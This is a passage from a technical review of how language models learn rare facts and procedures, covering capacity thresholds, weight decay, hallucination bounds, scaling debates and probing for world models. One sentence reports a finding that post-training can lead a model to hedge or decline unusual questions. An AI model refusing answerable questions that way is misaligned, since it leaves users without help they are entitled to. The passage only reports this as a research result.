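To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some much more common than others, and made the whole set 1% of the training text. For each model size, they went from the most common group to the rarest and noted the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. They had estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent means that a tenfold larger model learns facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times.

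For real models, the researchers used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, with the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. They used page views to approximate how often a fact appears on the web, and looked for the popularity above which a model answered 60% of questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families. The relationship is so loose that when the researchers used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion weights.

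Developers often choose data by testing it on a small model before paying to train a large one. If the facts in the data lie below the small model's threshold, the test will show no benefit, even though the large model would learn them.

### Getting facts over the threshold

A developer who can give knowledge only a fixed share of the corpus can raise the frequency of each fact by including fewer facts. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-weight models on text that was 20% biographies. When they included all 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was at chance. When they kept only a quarter and repeated each one more often, accuracy over the full set rose to 24%. Keeping just over half raised it to 40%. Keeping 62.5% pushed each person's frequency back below the threshold, and accuracy fell to 1%.

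Another way is to restate the facts in fewer tokens, so that the same amount of text repeats them more often. To test this, the researchers continued training an existing 410-million-weight model on Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people, adding lines that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. Adding lines equal to 10% of the length of the original biographies improved performance about fourfold, and at 30% the model learned about 20 times as many facts. Removing half of the biographies instead gave a fourfold gain.

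In these runs the models' average score on five general tests fell by less than two percentage points. The multiples are relative to a low baseline, because without the changes the model learned the real biographies slowly. A model also can't learn a fact that the developer has thrown away, and the short lines help only with facts that fit the format, so they would be of little use for an explanation or a proof.

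### Does the threshold apply to rare rules?

The theory assumes an ideal learner that always reaches the lowest loss its capacity allows. It also assumes that facts are random, independent of one another and unrelated to the web text, so they can't be compressed. This second assumption fits invented biographies well but real knowledge less well. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to blur in a mixed source such as Wikipedia, where different pieces of knowledge have different thresholds.

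A general rule breaks the assumption about compression. If a rule takes $c$ bits to store and saves $s$ bits on a share $f$ of tokens, each bit of capacity spent on it lowers the loss by

$$\frac{f \times s}{c}$$

For a random fact, $c$ equals $s$. For a rule, $c$ stays the same however many cases the rule covers. Storing the answers to all sums of two four-digit numbers would take more than a billion bits, and a procedure for addition presumably takes far fewer. But a rule that takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 5 bits per use must come up 200 times as often as a random fact to be worth storing. The theory gives no way to calculate $c$ for a procedure inside a neural network, so we can't use it to tell whether a seldom-used proof technique would be above the threshold. The slope experiment shows that thresholds for procedures exist, but not whether a model below the threshold misses the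 procedure because it would save too few bits for the space it takes or because training fails to find it. Gu and colleagues leave harder reasoning tasks to future work.

Some evidence suggests that rare knowledge is easier to learn when it shares structure with common knowledge. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on pairs of sentences in which only one used a rare noun or verb correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the words became rarer. However, models trained on 100 million words did better than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even on words that had appeared equally often. Those words made up a ten times smaller share of the larger corpus, so if knowledge only competed for space in the model, the results should have been worse. A likely explanation is that using a new word correctly depends mostly on grammar and general meaning,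 which the models learned better from the larger corpus but which would not help them learn a random birth date.

### Weight decay, wording and forgetting

Training settings can also exclude rare items, even from a model with plenty of capacity. Weight decay, which developers use to make training more stable, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The gradients for a common token regularly counteract this shrinkage, but those for a rare token do so only occasionally.

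In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion weights on film reviews, using several strengths of weight decay. They compared the ordinary loss with a balanced loss, which averages the loss within each token type, then weights all types equally. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary loss by a third, from 0.051 to 0.068, but more than doubled the balanced loss, from 0.066 to 0.163, so a developer who tracked only the ordinary loss would miss most of the damage.

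They also drew on an analysis by Dang and colleagues of a simplified network, in which the model does not learn a token at all if its count $n_k$ satisfies

$$n_k \le \lambda^2 N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, $N$ the number of training examples and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the decay raises this cutoff fourfold. The result describes the optimum, so longer training would not remove the cutoff either.

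The practical effect is probably modest. At a decay setting of 0.1, which is common for large models, the balanced loss rose only from 0.066 to 0.070, and even at a setting of 1 the models' accuracy per token type hardly changed. The models were also trained on a small dataset many times over, unlike a language model in pretraining. Like the optimiser experiments, these results concern rare tokens rather than rare facts.

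Counting how often a real fact appears is hard, because a page may refer to a football club by its full name, its city or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and things throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, and trained models with 170 million to 1 billion weights on that text. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question predicted accuracy better than page views did. Gu and colleagues used page views, which probably made the thresholds look less sharp than they are.

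The same models had no sharp frequency cutoff between the facts they learned and those they left out. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot about 5% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. It still did better on frequent facts overall, but an ideal learner would not forget a fact that keeps appearing in its training data. Wording may be part of the reason. Among the most frequent facts, those that the model answered correctly had a higher share of passages that named both the subject and the answer. A passage that uses "he" in place of a name may do little to help the model learn the fact. When a fact appeared during training also seemed to matter.

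Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages but gained little on rarer ones. This would be consistent with the idea that bigger models learn rarer facts if the threshold for models this small still lies among fairly common facts.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts are missing from a model because they never appeared in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects these gaps to hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Its argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern.

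Kalai and colleagues build on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. In a random sample, the share of draws whose result appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear in the corpus at all. A model that answers questions about these people must guess, and will be right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays, if people come up in questions as often as in the text.

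The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$; a question about a birthday has 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so the error rate is at least about 19% minus $\delta$.

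The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as fairly likely and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution. If the two totals differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, so pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

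This explanation and the knapsack theory apply to different failures. Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn facts that appeared thousands of times in their training data, though a larger model would have learned them. The errors that Kalai and colleagues describe are estimation errors, so a larger model trained on the same text would still make them. A developer can reduce these errors by adding the missing facts to the corpus or letting the model look them up.

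The training sample can't explain every fact a model invents. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of publications probably appear many times across the web, so few are likely to be missing from a large corpus. The statistical argument therefore doesn't imply that a model must make titles up. If a model still does, there must be another cause, possibly a threshold set by the model's capacity.

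Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score. They propose that a test should state a confidence level $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $t$ were 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only if the model was more than 90% sure.

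### Rare facts in frontier models

The largest models store nearly all the facts in some tests but have trouble recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,150 facts on Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage before it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

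For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Rarity made facts much harder to recall but had little effect on whether they were stored. The model mostly has these facts but fails to recall them, which is a milder problem than leaving them out. Smaller models left out more facts, as the knapsack theory would predict. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts with 1 billion weights and 23% with 27 billion.

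There are other reasons a model may leave out a fact it has stored. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens at each step, and these may include the right answer to an obscure question. They also report that post-training can lead a model to hedge or decline to answer when a question is unusual.

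Even a little-read Wikipedia article is fairly prominent, however, because developers favour Wikipedia when they choose training data. Li (2026) tested rarer knowledge in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest required the model to name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably answer these for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

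Across 93 open models with at least 135 million weights, scores on Li's factual questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models have been catching up with much larger predecessors. Li argues that better training can compress procedures but not arbitrary facts. The fit with size probably looks cleaner than it should, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed, but this filter would not obviously hide progress over time. The results therefore support a threshold for facts that moves with model size, but give little reason to expect the same limit for rules.

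A model may also keep the common version of a fact and lose the rare one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, searched web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected and found 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some pages say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The three best models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2 to 3% of the questions, but they gave both accounts on only 50 to 52%. In the Qwen 3.5 family, outright failures fell with size, from 81% at 2 billion weights to 8.5% at 397 billion, while the share of questions answered with both accounts rose from under 2% to 32%.

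Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in their corpus supported each account. Models gave both accounts more often when the less common one had more support, whereas support for the dominant one mainly predicted whether they gave either account at all. These counts are only a rough guide to what each model was trained on, because most developers do not publish their training data. The low rate of outright failure may not apply to the most obscure facts, which the researchers excluded by keeping only accounts they could confirm in an independent source such as Wikipedia. A model that gives only one date may also have stored the other, so some of the missing accounts may be failures of recall like those Calderon and colleagues found.

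## Does lower loss eventually require deep understanding?

A model that already predicts common patterns well can lower its loss only on the tokens it still gets wrong. Some of those are arbitrary, such as an obscure birthday, but others follow from a calculation, a character's motives or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a model trained on enough text must therefore learn to understand what the text describes. The scaling hypothesis itself is the broader claim that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, larger networks trained on more varied data will keep becoming more intelligent without new ideas.

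### The last bits

Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and measures its loss in bits per character. The figures are rough.

| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
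| About 2 | Word order that makes sentences meaningful |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, with a few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Everything a human reader uses to predict text |

Learning subtler patterns reduces the loss by less. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses 1 bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern estimates that a story's mistake of having somebody die and be alive again ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, though any reader would notice it. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

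A model can learn a separate routine for a very common problem, and it may see too few cases of a very rare one to do more than memorise the answers. In Gwern's account, general methods are most useful for problems between these extremes, which resemble one another without being too alike.

Text can be hard to predict without requiring deep understanding. After a model has learned the common patterns, its remaining loss includes many obscure facts and personal habits of style, as well as randomness that no model can remove. The machine-learning researcher Beren reports in an August 2026 blog post that good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics and code than on ordinary web text. A reader who understands a textbook's structure can predict its text fairly well, but that kind of understanding is less help when a blogger changes the subject or mentions a friend by name. A model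 could therefore lower its loss for a long time without reasoning any better.

Gwern raised this possibility in 2020 and also worried that teaching a model logic might take more text than exists. Gwern concluded from GPT-3's new abilities that neither problem had stopped progress.

### A theorem about the best predictor

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a version of the claim that prediction is enough. They consider tests that read the beginning of a real document followed by $k$ tokens, which either come from the document or were written by the model. A test outputs 1 if it detects a fault and 0 if not. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's tokens than on the real ones, averaged over all positions. If a test for unbalanced brackets finds a fault in 3% of the model's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its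 advantage is 0.02.

The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size forward. For any small number $\epsilon$, minimising the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size gives a model on which no test in a certain class has an advantage above $\epsilon$. The class contains every test that a recurrent network of size $\ell$ can carry out within a set time. A sufficient size for the model is

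$$O\left(\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^4}(\ell+k)\right)$$

which does not depend on the length of the documents.

To prove this, Cao and Vempala suppose that some test has an advantage $\alpha$. One could then improve the model by making every continuation that the test flags less probable, by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescaling the rest. This would lower the next-token loss by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

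and the improved model would need only a somewhat larger network. So if moving to that larger size lowers the best achievable loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no test in the class can have an advantage above $\epsilon$. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a bigger drop. A size picked at random from a long enough list avoids them with a probability of at least 90%. Nobody needs to know what the tests are.

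Cao and Vempala consider a corpus of mathematical derivations that a small network can check. Even without any reward for correctness, the best predictor of that corpus would produce derivations of up to $k$ tokens that pass the check about as often as the real ones.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss any network within the limits can reach, measured on the true distribution of text. It therefore bounds approximation error but assumes that estimation and optimisation error are zero. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that loss, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many training examples a model would need. Their tests also start from real text, not from a long passage the model has written.

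The running time can grow exponentially with $k$. Suppose each document gives a large number followed by its prime factors. A small test can check the factors, but finding them is believed to be infeasible. The network in the theorem may need an enormous number of steps for each token even if it has few nodes.

For rare structure, the main limitation is that the advantage is an average. If a skill matters in one window of text in a million, a model that fails every time gives a test an advantage of at most one in a million. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the theorem allows complete failure. Lowering $\epsilon$ to one in a million would rule that out, but would multiply the sufficient size by $10^{16}$. That size is only an upper bound, so a much smaller network might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

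### Prediction and truth

The best possible predictor also reproduces the mistakes in its corpus. In an August 2025 post, Beren argues that for this reason even perfect prediction of web text need not lead to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's.

At first, a model's answers become more accurate as its predictions improve. A model that learns to continue "5 + 4 =" with "9" has lowered its loss and learned some arithmetic. Later, better prediction stops making the answers more accurate, because further progress comes from modelling the errors and non sequiturs in the training text more precisely. Beren imagines a model that has worked out how to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. If a user typed "The solution to alignment is:", the correct solution would still be a bad prediction, because no web page contains it. Presenting the prompt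 as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, since on today's web such text mostly appears in discussions of prompting or on eccentric forums. Tuning on questions and answers doesn't help either, because it makes the model imitate a person who answers questions but doesn't know the solution.

This example concerns only a model's output, and Beren allows that models may already contain discoveries that prompts do not bring out. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, a prompt must supply about 20 bits of information to make that answer likely. For a hard question, a person who had that much information could almost work out the answer without the model. A critic that recognises right answers could supply the same information by choosing among many attempts. Beren therefore sees reinforcement learning as a partial solution, limited by what the critic can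 judge.

Beren's other argument, which is about learning, is that many different accounts of human psychology could fit the same body of text, and a model trained only on text cannot run an experiment to decide between them. Even a perfect statistical reasoner could not tell which was right, and more training on the same text would not help. This limits what a model can learn about the causes of text more than how well it can write. If a difference between possible causes never shows up in text, it cannot affect the model's predictions, but it could matter when someone uses the model to act in the world.

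Beren leaves open whether a model could recover the human thinking behind web text, which would be enough for human-level ability. The answer depends on the data as well as the objective. A model trained on random numbers would learn nothing, but the same loss applied to a large record of superintelligent behaviour could produce a superintelligent model.

### Chess records and chess engines

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar objection to chess. In its example, a model is trained to predict the next move in every recorded game, by amateurs and grandmasters. The model would learn to play both well and badly, and to use the King's Indian Defence more often in games from the 1960s than in games from the 1990s. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, fits in 3 to 4 megabytes.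 The post infers that at least 99.9% of the training data is irrelevant to winning, and that the waste is far greater in most other domains.

The size of a file of games and the size of an engine measure different things. The file is much larger than the patterns a model needs to predict the games, and it includes some random moves that no model could learn to predict. The engine's size doesn't reflect the work of examining millions of positions before each move. A model that chose moves without searching would probably need more stored knowledge to play equally well.

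Even by these figures, a large model may have room for good strategy as well as useless patterns. A four-megabyte engine takes up 32 million bits. At roughly 2 bits per weight, the storage estimate used earlier for facts, a model with a billion weights could hold 2 billion bits, so the engine would fill 1.6% of it. Whether training uses the space for strategy depends on how much each bit lowers the loss. In a corpus of chess games, knowledge of good moves helps predict moves in nearly every game, because even weak players often find a good move. Chess is rare in general web text, and Gu and colleagues' experiments show that a model can leave out rare knowledge altogether. Learning everything can therefore crowd out what matters, but the effect weakens as models grow, and it is clearest for arbitrary facts. Extra text may even help a model learn knowledge that shares structure with the rest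 of the corpus, as it helped the small models tested on rare words.

#### Does the no-free-lunch theorem help?

The post also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that a model can improve on one class of problems only by getting worse on another. The theorem is about average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally. Suppose a learner has seen the bits 010101 and must predict the next one. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so on average no method of guessing beats any other.

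But chess, law and English prose are not a uniform sample of all possible sequences. A model can improve on all three while getting worse at patternless sequences that nobody wants to predict, so the theorem does not imply that a model good at law must be worse at chess. A model of fixed size may face that trade-off, but the reason would be its limited capacity, which the knapsack theory explains without this theorem.

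#### Predicting weak players and strong ones

The post's complaint about imitation is sounder. Let $h$ be the moves so far, $m$ the next move and $s$ the strength of the player. A perfect predictor gives the next move the probability

$$P(m\mid h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(m\mid s,h)$$

Suppose masters play a winning sacrifice 80% of the time and weak players 5% of the time, and the game so far suggests a 10% chance that the player is a master. The predictor gives the sacrifice a probability of 12.5%. If a heading names a grandmaster, the probability rises to 80%. To get both predictions right, the model must be able to find the sacrifice, even though it would seldom play it unprompted. The post acknowledges that a user may therefore have to tell a model to play as Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion.

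Predicting weak players alone does not necessarily require strong play. If weak players never notice a combination, it doesn't affect their moves, so a perfect predictor of their games could miss it too. The model has to learn strong play because the corpus also contains strong players. It can still play better than the people it imitates if it always chooses the most probable move. For example, if every player finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes, the model will find the best move every time. It would still repeat any mistake that most players share.

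#### The replies

One reader objected in the comments that AI systems train on far more data and compute than a person does, so they could learn more about the world even with a learning method hundreds of times weaker. The author agreed that enough data and compute could overcome the inefficiency, but suspected this would be very difficult.

The reader also pointed out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small model could help train a larger one by rejecting its mistakes. The author accepted this for specific, objective checks, but not for a general judgement of whether an answer is good.

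They disagreed more sharply about evidence. The reader cited language models that solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author, who expects progress to stall on complex new games, replied that such games would be a fairer test because the training data might have included similar olympiad problems. That explanation for success in mathematics is harder to defend now that models prove new theorems.

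### How much does the next drop in loss buy?

Once the author grants that enough data and compute could work, the remaining disagreement with Gwern is about cost. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, had located the disagreement there four years before Beren's first post. The essay divides the case for scaling into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data.
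2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Affordable reductions in loss make models noticeably more intelligent.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three and doubts the fourth. The most valuable abilities might lie in a last sliver of loss too small to measure, and reaching it might take $10^{100}$ times as much compute, not ten times. Beren's 2025 post, by contrast, questions the third step when the goal is superhuman ability, because the corpus contains no examples of it.

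The main evidence for the fourth step was the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gwern estimated that the loss had roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the formula behind the second gives nats. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. If GPT-3 was much more capable, this correction helps the case for scaling, because a smaller drop produced the gain. However, by the same formula, lowering the loss by 28% takes 1,000 times as much compute, and halving it takes nearly 2 million times as much.

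nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured the gain properly. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Researchers had tuned BERT-Large on each task, while GPT-3 only saw examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts failed to bring out or its extra size had added little, and the published results could not settle which.

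The essay also argues that training should improve a model's worst predictions first, making it mediocre at everything before it is excellent at anything. Raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 20% lowers the loss by 1 bit, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by only 0.17 bits. This is true of probabilities on a single token, but the argument leaves out how often a skill helps and how much capacity it takes up. Gu and colleagues' models improved on web text while their knowledge of the biographies stayed at chance. In a note added when publishing the draft, several months after writing it, nostalgebraist reported that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, included some sudden gains at around 100 billion weights.

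In a comment on the essay, janus argued that small gains per token compound in long tasks, as they do in strict tests. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only about 0.013 bits per token, but it raises the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right from 37% to 90%. nostalgebraist replied that this produces a jump in performance only if the increase in scale happens to move accuracy through that range.

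They also disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. janus found that it sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% after ten examples and 76% when the prompt resembled Python documentation. The documentation-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always use the ability. nostalgebraist thought this dependence on context suggested that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure at all. It might instead store many programming tutorials in compressed form and, in effect, average over them. nostalgebraist conceded that a large enough model would have to learn the real procedure or stop improving, but thought that models had so much left to memorise that they would not reach this point for a long time.

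The essay predicted that little would come of larger models' abstract reasoning. That prediction was wrong, but not only because loss on web text fell. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* (2026), Goedecke considers GPT-4.5 a disappointment for pure scaling, because OpenAI had built a much larger successor to GPT-4 and didn't think it was good enough to call GPT-5. Goedecke attributes the biggest advances since then to reasoning and better reinforcement learning.

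Beren's 2026 post gives more weight to the choice of data. On web text, a model learns forum styles, news and celebrity gossip long before it learns serious mathematics. Lower loss still tends to come with better mathematics, but each reduction in loss brings much less improvement than the last. If developers choose text rich in mathematics and code, a smaller model can learn those skills with less training. Beren thinks this explains much of why small recent models outperform far larger old ones, and says that nobody now simply trains on web text with the ratio of model size to data that the early scaling laws recommended. These are a practitioner's impressions, not measurements, but they fit the evidence that how often a skill appears in the data affects when a model learns it.

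### Why Gwern now wants a different kind of training

Gwern has since changed position on what ordinary training can achieve. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay begun in 2024 and revised until 2026, still treats prediction as a route to intelligence but finds a gap in the 2020 argument. Even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do, yet it is far worse than people at most tasks. According to the 2020 essay, a model that matched the human loss of about 0.7 bits per character would have to understand everything a person does. A model could reach the same average without that understanding if it can make up for mistakes in reasoning with better guesses about names and stock phrases. Gwern suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter most, but does not know how they do it.

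The essay's explanation is that too much memorisation prevents abstraction. Gradient descent quickly finds a nearby solution that combines memorised text with statistical shortcuts. The shortcuts also work on new text similar to the training data, so the loss barely reveals that they fail on hard or unusual cases. A general procedure may require very different weights, and the model's predictions might have to get worse for a while before training reaches them. Memorising more facts can also take up capacity that the procedure needs.

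Gwern proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of varied and heavily filtered text. At 100 trillion, that is a million weights per word. Goedecke guesses that current practice is to train a model with 3 trillion weights on about 25 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 tokens per weight. In Gwern's proposal, the training steps would repeatedly grow and shrink. Large steps would "catapult" the network out of solutions that rely on memorization, and small ones would let it settle into a better solution. Gwern expects a network this large to have smooth paths between distant solutions, so that it could reach a general one without a huge amount of data. It would remember little of its text and do badly on ordinary benchmarks until late in training.

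In a cheaper trial, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and compare how quickly different training methods improve on them with scale. Gwern's method might start worse, but if its errors fell faster, it would eventually overtake ordinary training. Researchers could then examine the network for a real arithmetic procedure.

Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" and reports no experiment that tests it. Goedecke finds the idea attractive but mentions two pieces of evidence against it. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train good models on very little text, has run for four years without a large leap in generalisation, and a model with 9 billion weights trained on limited data also showed no leap. Gwern could answer that these models were too small or trained too briefly, which makes the proposal hard to refute without an enormous training run. Goedecke cites an AI model's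 estimate that the full version would cost 3 to 10 billion dollars. For weeks or months of that run, the training loss would be close to zero and performance on new text would not improve, so the developers could not easily tell a slow success from a failure.

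## Do next-token models learn the process behind their data?

Two models can have almost the same loss even if one has learned the process behind its data and the other has learned a set of separate rules that usually give the same predictions. To tell them apart, researchers train small models on data from a process they know completely, such as a board game or travel through a city's streets, and examine what the models have learned. Early results seemed to conflict, partly because the tests measured different things.

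### How researchers look for hidden structure

In probing, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to read some fact, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes an input. If the probe works on new inputs, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning.

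To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing its internal activity partway through a computation and checking whether the output changes as expected. They also make random edits for comparison, because almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow. Probing and intervention can find only the structure that researchers thought to look for, so a negative result may mean that the model stores the structure in another form.

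Researchers can use a transfer test to look for evidence that a model has learned the hidden structure behind its data, without knowing how the model stores it. They tune the model on a few examples of a new task that depends on the same structure, then check whether it gets other cases right. Success suggests that the model uses that structure. Failure is harder to interpret, because tuning may not draw on everything the model has learned.

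### Othello boards and hidden states

In Othello, two players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. The researchers could use probes to read the contents of the board from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit.

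Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board is easier to find if the probe labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a very simple probe works well.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token from a process with three hidden states. At each step the process outputs a token and may change state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can calculate the probability of each of the three. These probabilities add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for different token sequences form a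 fractal. When the researchers projected the transformer's internal activity onto a plane, the result closely matched this fractal.

This process was a favourable case because different beliefs about its hidden state always imply different probabilities for the next token, so a model must distinguish those beliefs to predict perfectly. In other processes, two different states can allow the same next tokens for a long time, so learning to distinguish them lowers the loss much less.

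### Planning inside language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence from a full-sized language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the activity representing "rabbit", both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. The model also took intermediate steps on factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Dallas being in Texas and then linked Texas to Austin.

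Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They say a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In one test, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows.

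The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the activity that represented the upcoming noun made models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct but had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", so looking ahead mattered mainly when the more common article was wrong.

The same models showed little planning over longer distances. The larger ones completed more than half of a set of couplets with a correct rhyme, but even they seldom shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that a model can hold information about its future output without using it to plan, and that whether it does depends on its size and architecture. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the main Qwen models had also been through post-training, so these experiments don't show how much planning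 comes from next-token prediction alone.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model that always identifies exactly which next tokens are legal has fully recovered the rules of its world. But a model that is almost always right may be far from recovering them. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

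The researchers therefore designed tests of predictions further ahead. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments and trained models on routes, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One set contained only shortest paths. Another contained paths that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, as a driver might choose in traffic. A third contained random walks.

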